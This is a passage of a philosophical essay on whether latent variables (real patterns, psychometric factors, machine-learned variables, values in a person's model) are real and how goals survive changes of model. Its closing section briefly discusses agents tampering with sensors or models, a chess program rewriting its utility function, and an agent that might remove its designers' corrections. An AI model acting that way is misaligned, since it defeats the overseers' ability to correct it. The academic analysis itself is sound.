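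Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He illustrates this with six frames of 900 dots. A program printed each frame as ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form five black bars, and then added random noise. Notes on an anthology edited by Bedau and Humphreys give the noise levels for frames A to F as 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50%.

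Listing a frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett doesn't count the bits, so suppose that the rule takes 40. Stating the number of exceptions, k, takes another 10, since ten bits can encode any number up to 1,023. There are C(900, k) ways to place k exceptions among 900 dots, so picking out the right one takes log₂ C(900, k) bits. The total is

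50 + log₂ C(900, k).

| Frame | Noise | Exceptions | Length of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 120 bits |
| B | 10% | 90 | 468 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 775 bits |
| E | 33% | 297 | 868 bits |
| F | 50% | 450 | 945 bits |

The bars are therefore real in every frame except F, as Dennett also concludes. Listing the position of each exception, at 10 bits apiece, would take 900 bits for the exceptions in frame B alone, which is no shorter than sending the frame dot by dot. A less clumsy method does save bits, so the test requires only that a shorter description exist. Calling the frames "A" to "F" and sending one letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because a scheme with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long.

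Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Jones sees bars in an array of dots and treats the 33% of dots that don't fit as noise. Brown finds a further regularity in that noise and gets only 5% of the dots wrong. If they bet $1 a dot at even odds, Jones makes 34 cents a bet on average and Brown makes 90 cents. But Brown's pattern takes more work to apply, and if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones earns $1.02 to Brown's 90 cents. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that there may be no ground for calling one person right and the other wrong.

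He calls his position mild realism and applies it to minds. By crediting a person with beliefs and desires, anyone can predict that the person will duck when a brick comes at them. Trying to predict this by tracing the photons from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve would be hopeless. By this standard, a person's decision is as good a candidate for reality as the bars in frame D.

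### If fluids are fictions

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024) takes the argument further with the example of a sealed box of fluid. At one level of description, the box contains about 10²⁴ atoms, whose positions and velocities take 6 × 10²⁴ numbers to specify. At another, it contains a continuous fluid, and a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature describe it completely. Physicists can derive the equations for the fluid from those for the atoms, but the equations for the atoms contain no term for a fluid. Wallace holds that the fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of the atoms, and that it is real because theories that include it explain and predict so well.

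He argues that anyone who calls the fluid a convenient way of talking about atoms must say the same of atoms, which are patterns in something smaller, and of electrons, which are patterns in quantum fields. The best theory of those fields is itself an approximation to something that physicists can only speculate about, and many of them expect even space and time to emerge from a deeper level. By this reasoning, every entity in every confirmed theory would be a fiction, and so would the scientists who confirmed those theories.

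This is a strong reason not to call something a fiction merely because it isn't fundamental. But variable non-realism uses a different test, which is whether the physical state fixes the variable's value. Someone who knew the state of every atom could work out the density of the fluid in each region, as precisely as the idea of density allows, but knowing the state of every fish wouldn't let them work out the fish farmer's mean, m. Wallace doesn't discuss variables like m, so a non-realist can agree with him that fluids, atoms and beliefs are real and still deny that the physical state fixes m.

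Wallace also has a doubt about his own criterion, because it isn't clear what the word "real" adds. A scientist who uses a pattern and calls it real does the same work as one who uses it without the label. He responds by treating the mathematics of a theory as its primary description of the world, and any list of objects as a translation into ordinary language. More than one translation may work. For example, a physicist can take density as basic and derive mass from it, or do the reverse, without changing any calculation. People choose between translations partly for convenience, though the mathematical facts behind them are not a matter of choice. This is a fairly relaxed realism, much of which a non-realist could accept.

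Others think a variable must be more than useful to be real. Wrenn (2010), in *The Unreality of Realization*, argues that a theory can be true even if no property corresponds to its predicates. One person can be another's father without fatherhood existing as a third thing. Wrenn would count a property as real only if it makes a difference to what things do or can do. The lost-sock centre fails this test, and it isn't obvious that m would pass.

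### Too many patterns

Another difficulty with Dennett's test is that incompatible patterns can both pass it. He treats each frame as a window on a much larger body of data. Frame D fits the description "bars throughout, with these exceptions", which takes 120 bits. It fits "bars for the first 900 dots and solid black after that, with these exceptions" equally well. The extra clause might add 20 bits, which leaves the total far below the 900 bits needed to list every dot. Both descriptions therefore pass, but beyond the frame the second predicts black wherever the first predicts a white bar.

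Dennett could answer, correctly, that anyone who bets on solid black will soon be broke, but this replaces the test of compression with a test of future success, which nobody can apply in advance. He could also prefer the shortest description. This rules out solid black, but descriptions can tie, and a change of notation can reverse a small difference in length. Once people allow for noise, they can split any dataset into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways.

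Some patterns that people find in data are plainly spurious. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* describes researchers who, to warn neuroscientists against over-interpreting their data, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, whose work the article describes, wants to keep the compressibility test but improve it. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines the traditional justification for real patterns, and proposes a revised research programme.

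### When observers have to agree

Independent discovery may be better evidence than compression that a variable is real. If two people who think differently arrive at the same variable, it is harder to attribute it to either person's taste. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have picked out most of the plausible meanings before hearing it. They ask when one observer can be sure that their latent variable will translate into another observer's, even though two models can make the same predictions using entirely different internal variables.

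Suppose two sealed envelopes each hold a card. The cards are always the same colour, red or black, but each also carries a number from 1 to 10 that someone drew at random and separately. Write X₁ and X₂ for the contents of the envelopes, and Λ for the colour. Then Λ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the observations are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know the colour, one card reveals nothing more about the other.
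- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough to determine Λ: there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Opening either envelope reveals the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Mediation is close to the condition Wentworth uses to decide when two copies of a program count as separate agents.

Suppose that Alice uses colour as her latent variable and Bob uses a different one. They agree on the probability of every possible pair of cards and on treating the evidence as two envelopes. Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, but he can otherwise choose any variable he likes. By the theorem, Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. If Bob's variable did not determine the colour, someone who knew its value could still learn about the second card by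 looking at the first, which mediation forbids.

The converse also holds. Bob could use the entire contents of either envelope as his variable, since either satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from each envelope alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable can be translated into the other, and they differ only in their labels. Otherwise, his may contain extra information, such as the number on the first card.

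Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of the theorem that tolerates error. In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side won the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and most of it comes from coins that are nearly fair. The batches are independent given the bias, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

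This is probably the realist's best mathematical result, because it shows that observers sometimes *have* to share a variable. But it doesn't show that the physical world fixes that variable. An exact natural latent is a function of what the observers see, so a complete description of the cards settles the colour. But the variables in dispute satisfy redundancy only roughly. Half the fish in the farmer's tank would determine m to within about 7 g, compared with 5 g for the whole tank. Two farmers with the same model would translate each other's m perfectly, but neither would know its value.

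The theorem also assumes that the observers already make the same predictions. The two farmers with different hunches about m would expect different weights for the next fish, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. People can also agree about something that doesn't exist. If the animator put a scratch on the squirgle's left side, two people who watch the video in separate rooms will both report it.

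### What a test score measures

Psychologists have argued for longer than anyone else about whether latent variables are real. In 1904, Charles Spearman developed factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations between people's scores on different tests by a few unobserved "factors", such as general intelligence. The scores should be independent once we hold the factors fixed, so the factors have to satisfy the mediation condition.

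The statistician Brian Everitt took a non-realist view in 1984, in a passage that *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes. He complained that researchers name a factor and then treat it as something over and above the test scores. He thought "verbal ability" was only shorthand for the observation that certain tests correlate, though the shorthand could be extremely helpful. The argument was still going on in 2024, when Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* criticized the personality psychologist William Revelle for having recently compared latent variables to the Easter bunny.

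Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make the main case for realism in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). They argue that the standard models make sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the measurements. Suppose a psychologist fits a model of intelligence to some test data and concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane. The psychologist could be wrong, and can use the model to calculate the probability of that. But the conclusion can be wrong only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. More generally, a quantity can be estimated only if it has a true value.

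They think Bayesian statistics makes the commitment even clearer. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of the latent variable. Because these probabilities add up to 1, the Bayesian is certain that the variable has one of those values.

The view that a latent variable is nothing but a summary of test scores has a different problem, which is that each set of questions would define its own variable. A test with questions a and b would measure something different from a test with questions b and c. But psychologists often place people who answered different questions on one scale, which would make no sense if the tests measured different variables.

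Borsboom and colleagues also point to the direction of causation. In the usual model of dominance, a person's dominance influences how they answer questions such as whether they would make a good military leader. In the usual model of socioeconomic status, the influence runs the other way, because a pay rise changes someone's status and not the reverse. A fictional variable could easily summarise income, education and neighbourhood, but it is harder to see how one could influence someone's answers.

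A non-realist can fairly reply to the argument from error that a model can contain a true value for someone to be wrong about even if the world doesn't, as Wentworth's imagined computer programs show. The error also has practical consequences, because if the psychologist has overrated John, further questions will probably lower his estimate. The non-realist can answer the Bayesian version with de Finetti's theorem, which shows that beliefs about tosses alone are enough to derive a distribution over a hidden bias, with probabilities that add up to 1. Borsboom and colleagues concede that they have shown only that realism is the natural interpretation, and they leave non-realists to work out another.

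The argument from the arrows is harder to dismiss, but a good fit between model and data doesn't show that the arrows are right. Borsboom and colleagues themselves cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher scored the results as answers to test questions. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, even though that model assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability, and no ability was involved. They also cite a proof that a model with five continuous factors predicts the same averages, variances and correlations as a model with six distinct types of people. The "Big Five" personality traits might therefore be a "Big Six" of personality types, and the correlations that psychologists usually analyse couldn't distinguish the two. These models are as incompatible as any two descriptions of frame D, and both compress the data.

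Borsboom and colleagues, who are realists about latent variables, accept that differences in intelligence between people can cause differences in scores. But they deny that this shows Einstein's intelligence causing Einstein's answers, because the data compare people with one another and don't follow any one of them over time. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom discusses Weinberger's objection that a latent variable that causes anything must do so within individual people. The disagreement matters for using such a variable in a decision, because a person deciding what to do wants to know what will happen if they themselves change.

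In a later paper, *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden propose that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. This makes realism a requirement for validity, but leaves open how anyone could find out whether a test meets these conditions.

### A test for a single cause

Some of these claims turn out to be testable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, start from the usual model, in which a person's answer to question i is

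Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ.

Here η is the latent factor, εᵢ is random error, and λᵢ is the question's *loading*, or how strongly the answer depends on the factor. One factor could fit the correlations between the answers even if each answer reflected something with its own separate effects. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the factor, and not anything specific to the questions, affects people's lives, though researchers often check the fit and then assume this.

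Suppose, however, that the assumption is true. Take some outside variable Z, such as whether a person received a treatment, and compare two groups with different values of Z. Any difference between their answers must come through η. If the groups differ by D in their average η, their average answers to question i must differ by λᵢD. Since D is the same for every question,

[E(Xᵢ | Z = z) − E(Xᵢ | Z = z*)] / λᵢ

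must also be the same for every question. In other words, the differences must be proportional to the loadings. If one question has a loading of 0.8 and another 0.4, a treatment that raises the first answer by 0.4 must raise the second by 0.2. If the second doesn't move, a single factor can't be carrying the effect. Z can equally be an outcome, such as death, and the rule holds even if other causes confound the relationship.

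They applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. An earlier study of 12,998 people had found that those in the top third of scores were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as those in the bottom third. That study also looked at the statements one at a time:

| Statement | Risk of death, top third relative to bottom third |
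|---|---|
| "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | 0.75 |
| "The conditions of my life are excellent" | 0.79 |
| "I am satisfied with my life" | 0.72 |
| "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" | 0.85 |
| "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" | 0.98 |

Having no regrets made almost no difference. With data on 12,135 people, the test rejected the hypothesis of a single causal factor, and the probability of so large a discrepancy by chance was about 1 in 10¹¹. This test assumes that the random errors in different answers are independent. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore ran another test that doesn't need the loadings or that assumption, using four groups defined by survival and earlier exercise. It rejected the single factor just as firmly.

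They don't conclude that the scale is bad. It summarises several things that people care about, and it predicts who will die. But the result rules out a single underlying quantity, "life satisfaction", that accounts for the scale's relationship with mortality. The scale has much the same fault as total cholesterol, because it combines things with different effects. Without the fifth statement, the others might all relate to mortality in the same way, though perhaps not to other outcomes.

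So a variable can be predictive, compact and relied on by thousands of researchers without referring to a single cause. That counts against the realist's inference from usefulness. But the test also helps realists, because it shows that data can contradict their claim. If a factor passed with many treatments and outcomes, that would be evidence for it, though not proof. It wouldn't show that the physical world fixes the factor's value, since the rule constrains only the average answers of groups.

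### Variables that machines discover

Machine learning raises the question in a new form, because a program can find a variable that predicts accurately before anyone knows what the variable refers to. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It could be right about every photograph it had been given and still fail on one of a wolf indoors.

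He proposes that a variable belongs to a system's physics if its relationship to what it predicts would hold under every change that the relevant theory treats as irrelevant. If any of these changes would break it, the variable is only a *proxy*. Scientists can *certify* a variable when they have good reason to think the relationship would hold under all these changes, including those that nobody has tried. They need independent grounds for deciding which changes are irrelevant, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by declaring afterwards that the change was relevant.

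His example of a case that passes is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up or down. Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a neural network to summarise a small block of spins so that the summary carried as much information as possible about spins far away. They did not give the network the laws of the model, but it arrived at the summary that physicists already used, which records the direction of the majority of spins in the block. From this summary, they estimated a number that describes how the magnet behaves near its critical temperature and got 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

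A good estimate wouldn't be enough to certify the variable. But physicists have a well-tested theory of which changes to such a magnet, including changes to the shape of the grid, don't affect its large-scale behaviour. A mathematical result also explains why this kind of training should pick out the features that matter at long distances. Freeborn concludes that the variable would deserve certification even if nobody had recognised it as the majority rule.

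"Softness", which a program learned from simulations of liquids that turn into glass, is the case that fails, at least for now. It is a weighted sum of facts about a particle's neighbours, and it predicts which particles are about to shift. Roughly 90% of those on the verge of moving have positive softness. But physicists disagree about what causes the glass transition, so no accepted theory identifies the changes that softness ought to survive. Freeborn also cites an experiment on a model whose true energy barrier to movement was known. With realistic amounts of data, the same method underestimated the barrier, although its predictions remained accurate. He concludes only that nobody is yet justified in saying whether softness is a proxy.

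Having a value fixed by the physical state isn't enough to make a variable real either. Anyone who knew where the particles were could calculate softness exactly, but that doesn't settle whether softness governs anything. Freeborn says that certification leaves the question of realism open. A realist can take a certified variable as evidence of real structure, while someone more cautious can accept the same predictions about untested cases without drawing that conclusion.

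### Testing the choice and the prediction

None of these authors applies their test to Newcomb's problem, but we can work out roughly how the problem's variables would do. The physical state fixes the movement of the hand and the line in the notebook, so the more interesting question is whether the two also share a real variable.

Such a variable easily passes Dennett's test. For the earlier record of 10,000 games with a 99% accurate predictor, listing every choice and every prediction takes 20,000 bits. Listing the choices and the 100 games in which the prediction differed takes about 10,800. But this saving is available under every model that fits the record, whichever act is best according to that model.

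The common variable also comes close to being a natural latent. Someone who knows only the prediction has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty left about the choice, and vice versa. With a perfect predictor, the uncertainty would be zero. One-boxers and two-boxers who accept the same statistics can therefore translate between their variables almost without loss. This doesn't bring them closer to agreement, because the theorem covers only predictions from observations, which they never disagreed about.

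The proportionality test is more revealing because it measures the effects of outside influences. Suppose a person's disposition at 7:00 determines their act and also determines the prediction with 99% accuracy. If a lecture the day before turned an extra 10% of people into one-boxers, the share of one-box acts would rise by 10 percentage points and the share of one-box predictions by 9.8. Every influence that works through the disposition must keep this ratio. A change in the brain at 7:59 can break it by raising the share of one-box acts by 10 points without altering any predictions. So one variable can stand for both the choice and the prediction as long as nothing interferes after 7:00. Two-boxers think a person making up their mind at 8:00 is such an interference.

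How Freeborn's criterion applies depends on how the predictor works, which the usual statement of the problem leaves out. If the predictor runs a faithful simulation, an engineer could list in advance the changes that shouldn't matter, such as the player's mood or the colour of the boxes, provided the simulation includes them. The link between choice and prediction might then deserve certification. If the predictor goes by nationality, the link is a proxy, and it will fail once enough Scots change their minds. If nobody knows how the predictor works, then, as with softness, we have a record of successful predictions, here 99% correct, but no theory of which changes that success would survive.

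## Caring about things that exist only in a model

The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are variables too. They are sums of money, but people mostly want money for the sake of other things, such as a friend's happiness or the health of a forest. Nobody observes these directly. People infer the friend's happiness from tone of voice, and the forest's health from leaves and birdsong. Happiness and health are therefore latent variables, and if some useful latent variables refer to nothing, a person could want something that doesn't exist.

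### What a person wants for a friend

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth models a person as an agent who maximises expected utility over the variables in the agent's own causal model. Most of these variables are latent. The person wants a friend to *be* happy, not just to seem happy, so the utility function's input is the variable itself, not the person's estimate of it. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living well, and never find out. Wentworth also imagines paying to have our names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver left the names off, we would not have got what we wanted, and we might never know.

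An agent can act on values like these without calculating its total utility. Suppose utility is a sum with one term for each person in the world, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only person 3. The agent only has to compare f(X₃) under each option, because the other terms cancel. So someone can care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them. It also means nobody could work out all of a person's values from their choices, because those choices give no evidence about the terms they never affect.

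Wentworth describes two claims about values that both seem true but are hard to reconcile. The first is that people value the actual state of the world rather than their picture of it. The second is that the inputs to their values are high-level things, some of which may not exist. The inputs can't be complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means. Trees are a fairly easy case, because an alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

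### If there are no ghosts

Wentworth's hard case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied by merely believing that they are. Wentworth says that because people's values are defined within their models, it is a "type error" to talk about whether the real world satisfies them. (Programmers use this term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.)

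At first the example looks harmless. Suppose the person thinks that burning incense would make ghosts happy if there were any, values this at 1,000, and counts the cost of the incense as 1. If p is the probability that ghosts exist, burning incense is worth

1,000p − 1.

This is 499 when p is one half and 9 when p is 1%. Once p falls below 0.1%, the incense isn't worth buying. The person values happy ghosts as much as ever, but this no longer affects what they do. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) agrees that this version poses no problem, because if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry whether they are sad.

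Demski therefore makes the example harder. Suppose you and almost everyone you know try to keep your ancestors' ghosts happy, and you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives this way. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. You might keep your other values and drop the explanation. You might drop everything you had justified by ghosts, which would leave you with pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or you might go through your values one by one, asking which you would have come to hold anyway. He thinks this is still not a problem if your beliefs already include a response to the news that you trust. It is a problem if you can predict your reaction but don't think it would be a good guide to what matters.

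One commenter doubts that many people are in this position, since most of what moves someone to protect their family doesn't depend on ghosts. Another points out that if there are no ghosts, something else must explain why people burn incense for them, perhaps conformity or a liking for incense, and that some of these explanations may look a bit like values. These replies are convincing about incense but less so about honesty in Demski's version, where the person did rely on ghosts to explain why honesty mattered.

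Depression is a more ordinary example. Demski says many psychologists regard it as a cluster of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. He imagines a helper who fully understands how these problems interact but has no variable for "depression", and a person who can think only in terms of depression and wants to get rid of it. The helper shouldn't just convince the person that the depression is cured, and adopting the person's cruder model would lead to worse treatment. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models, but Demski objects that there may be no good translation. He would have the helper use a model that, *according to the person's own beliefs*, tracks depression well. People already defer this way when they trust an outstanding psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed someone is. Since hidden variables may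 not objectively exist, Demski thinks it is up to the person to say what counts as a more accurate model of those variables.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) gives a similar case, in which an eighteenth-century altruist asks whether animals have souls. One could explain modern theories of moral status, but the altruist may well walk away. Or one could answer yes or no, assuming the question was really about something that exists, such as whether animals matter morally.

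### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined, it may no longer be able to tell which states meet its goal.

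De Blanc proposes a map, φ, from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent values a new state at the average value of the old states it maps to. To find φ, a program searches for maps in both directions that make each model's predictions match the other's as closely as possible.

His test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the two corridors, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The program matched the new middle location to the old second and third locations, with a probability of about one half each.

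This is the sensible answer, but a different goal shows how much depends on the method. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the new second location would be worth 1 and the new middle location about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from how de Blanc chose to match the models, not from anything in the corridor, and another way of matching them could give a different number.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggests avoiding the crisis by giving the agent a loose basic model from the start and defining its goals in that model. Every more detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map back to the basic model. The agent can then learn a great deal about the world without losing its goals. But the basic model has to be compatible with whatever the agent discovers, so a person whose basic model required ghosts would be no better off.

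### Being wrong about what you value

A person can also be uncertain about the values themselves. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell begin with familiar remarks, such as someone saying they thought they wanted a thing but found it disappointing when they tried it. Such a remark describes a mistaken belief about a value, not just a change of urge. They propose that the brain treats its reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust, as evidence about what the person values.

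One example is escamoles, a dish that someone tries and enjoys. The person then hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and values the dish less. Someone else mentions that the dish is healthy, which raises its value again without any new feeling of reward. Finally, the person reflects that they would probably feel disgust at eating any insect, whatever their values were, and discounts the disgust.

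To illustrate that last step with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that eating escamoles goes against the person's values, and that they would feel disgust 90% of the time if it does. If they would feel disgust only 10% of the time otherwise, feeling it raises the 50% to 90%. But if a built-in aversion to insects means they would feel disgust 80% of the time even when eating escamoles doesn't go against their values, feeling it raises the 50% only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

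To explain what these beliefs are about, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to the squirgle, an invented object that viewers can learn about only from a television screen. For values, the stream of reward signals takes the place of the screen. On this view, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of valuations gives a compact account of those signals. Wentworth and Lorell say that people's reward signals might turn out to have no such account, in which case a sceptic who thinks there are no values to estimate would be right.

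On this account, someone is wrong about their values when their estimate differs from the valuations that best explain their rewards. Suppose a person thinks they value power even at some cost to others, then finds they are squeamish about harming anyone to get it. If they would have been just as squeamish before, their values haven't changed and they have only learned more about them, like a viewer who notices a patch that was on the squirgle all along. If ageing or having a child changes a person's rewards for years, it is more natural to say that their values changed. A rush from a drug is like half the screen turning blue, which a viewer would blame on the television, not the squirgle.

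A commenter describes rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it, and then find it rewarding. The commenter thinks it is more illuminating to say that the rats value a stable bodily state throughout than that they stop disliking salt and start liking it. One reply is that this is right, provided that the single value compresses the reward signals better than two successive values would. That seems reasonable, but then whether a rat's values have changed can depend on how one measures description length, which was already a weakness of Dennett's test for real patterns.

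Another commenter objects to the treatment of drugs. Some users say a drug is hijacking their reward system, while others say they love it. The commenter thinks the difference is whether they like the idea of *themselves* pursuing the drug. If so, a user who calls the rush a broken screen may be expressing a view of themselves more than a discovery about the signal.

### Values without a lowest level

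If a person's values depend on variables in their model, a theory of rational preference shouldn't require that person to rank complete physical worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski criticises a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration the universe is in, its preferences are a function that gives each configuration a number, and a computer program could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

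On this view, someone who values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Someone who knows a world's physical state also can't be uncertain about how good it is. The fish farmer could therefore value the average weight of the fish, but not m, because the state of the tank doesn't determine m.

Demski prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised and Ethan Bolker put into axioms. It assigns probabilities and values directly to events, or propositions, such as "the forest is healthy". If A₁, A₂ and so on are mutually exclusive ways for A to be true, and together cover every way, the value of A is

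V(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) · V(Aᵢ).

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends, during which the swimmer may or may not get cramp. Suppose the chance of cramp is 10%, a swim with cramp is worth −20 and a swim without it is worth 10. Then

V(swim) = 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

The −20 is also an average, since a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. If the chance of drowning is 5%, and the swim is worth −400 with drowning and 0 with cramp alone, the average is 0.05 × (−400) + 0.95 × 0 = −20. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be split further in this way, so there is no final level of outcomes whose values are independent of probabilities.

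The formula requires the values at different levels to agree, but it doesn't fix which level comes first. Someone who is sure that the swim is worth 7 and a swim without cramp is worth 10 can work out that a swim with cramp must be worth (7 − 9)/0.1 = −20. Similarly, a person can start with a value for "the forest is healthy" and never decide which arrangements of atoms count as a healthy forest. The farmer can assign a probability and a value to "m is above 800 g", even though no fact about the tank settles whether it is true.

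The framework permits this way of thinking but doesn't require it. Broome treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and a realist can use the same formula. EDT also uses this formula to choose between acts, but adopting it as an account of value doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing. Broome thinks the formula gives the wrong advice in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, though it correctly implies that cooperating would be better *news*. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that CDT can be stated in the same framework with a different rule for choosing.

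However, the framework doesn't solve the problem of the ghosts. Bolker's axioms leave out any proposition with probability zero, so someone who is certain there are no ghosts has no preferences about whether ghosts are happy. This fits the harmless version of the example, but it doesn't help the person in Demski's harder version decide what to think about honesty.

### In defence of utility functions

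Demski's argument against computable utility functions involves a button that an agent may push on any day. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program could read through a complete history of the world, looking for a push. But if the agent never pushes the button, the program runs forever without giving an answer.

An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a 25% chance that it never will, and spreads the other 75% over the days, giving each day half as much as the day before. At the start, its prospects are worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After three days without a push, the chance that it ever will has fallen to about 27%, and its prospects are worth about −4.5. The agent can calculate these values without looking through an infinite history.

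A reviewer in the comments isn't persuaded. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pushed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The probability that the button is pushed on any given day is computable, but the probability that it is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. So valuing events doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate the values it needs. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

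The reviewer agrees that defining preferences over physical states is a real problem, since an agent's understanding of physics may change. But in the reviewer's view, the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how an agent should revise its values as it learns. The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps utility functions but changes how agents take expectations.

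Another critic argued that a utility function doesn't need complete worlds as inputs. In the button example, it needs only two inputs, "pushed at some point" and "never pushed", and all the difficulty is then in the probabilities. Demski wondered in reply whether they still disagreed about anything. He later said he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining the claim about computability with separate points about beliefs and values.

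The critics are right that a non-realist about variables can still use utility functions. Wentworth uses one in *The Pointers Problem*, with latent variables as its inputs. The non-realist has to give up only the claim that the inputs are complete physical states, and doesn't have to take a side in the argument about computability.

### Editing the model

An agent whose goal is to have certain observations can cheat by tampering with its sensors. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) tries to prevent this by defining the goal in terms of a model that the agent learns from its observations and actions. But the agent might then cheat by tampering with the model instead. For example, someone who wants ghosts to be happy could talk themselves into believing that they are. If nothing outside the model determines whether ghosts are happy, this person may seem to have got what they wanted.

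The usual reply is that the agent judges such a change by the values it has *before* making it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program discounts each later step by 10%. If it plays on, it earns an average of 0.5 per step under its current utility function, for a total value of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If it makes the edit, it stops playing and earns nothing by that function, so the edit is worth 0. By the new function, the edit is worth 1/0.1 = 10. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future.

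Their result covers changes to an agent's utility function and policy but not to its beliefs, though the same reasoning seems to work for those too. Suppose the fish farmer cares about m for next year's tank, and expects it to be 820 g with a better feed and 800 g with the old one. The farmer could also keep the old feed and adopt a more hopeful prior, which would lead them to believe that m was 830 g. But the farmer evaluates this option with their present model, under which m would still be 800 g, so they choose the better feed.

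But the reply is weaker for m than for a friend's happiness. If you persuade yourself that a miserable friend is happy, you are wrong about the friend, and you may find out by calling them. Two farmers can agree about every fish and still disagree about m, so only the farmer's existing model counts against the hopeful prior. A farmer who hasn't yet settled on a prior has no such model. The farmer could choose the prior that predicts best, but there may be too few fish to tell the priors apart.

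Judging every change by present values also has a drawback. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an agent whose utility function only approximates what its designers intended, and whose design includes later corrections. The agent might calculate that removing the corrections would better serve its current function, and the approximation would then never improve. A person who treated their current opinions about what matters as final would have the same reason to avoid anything that might change them.

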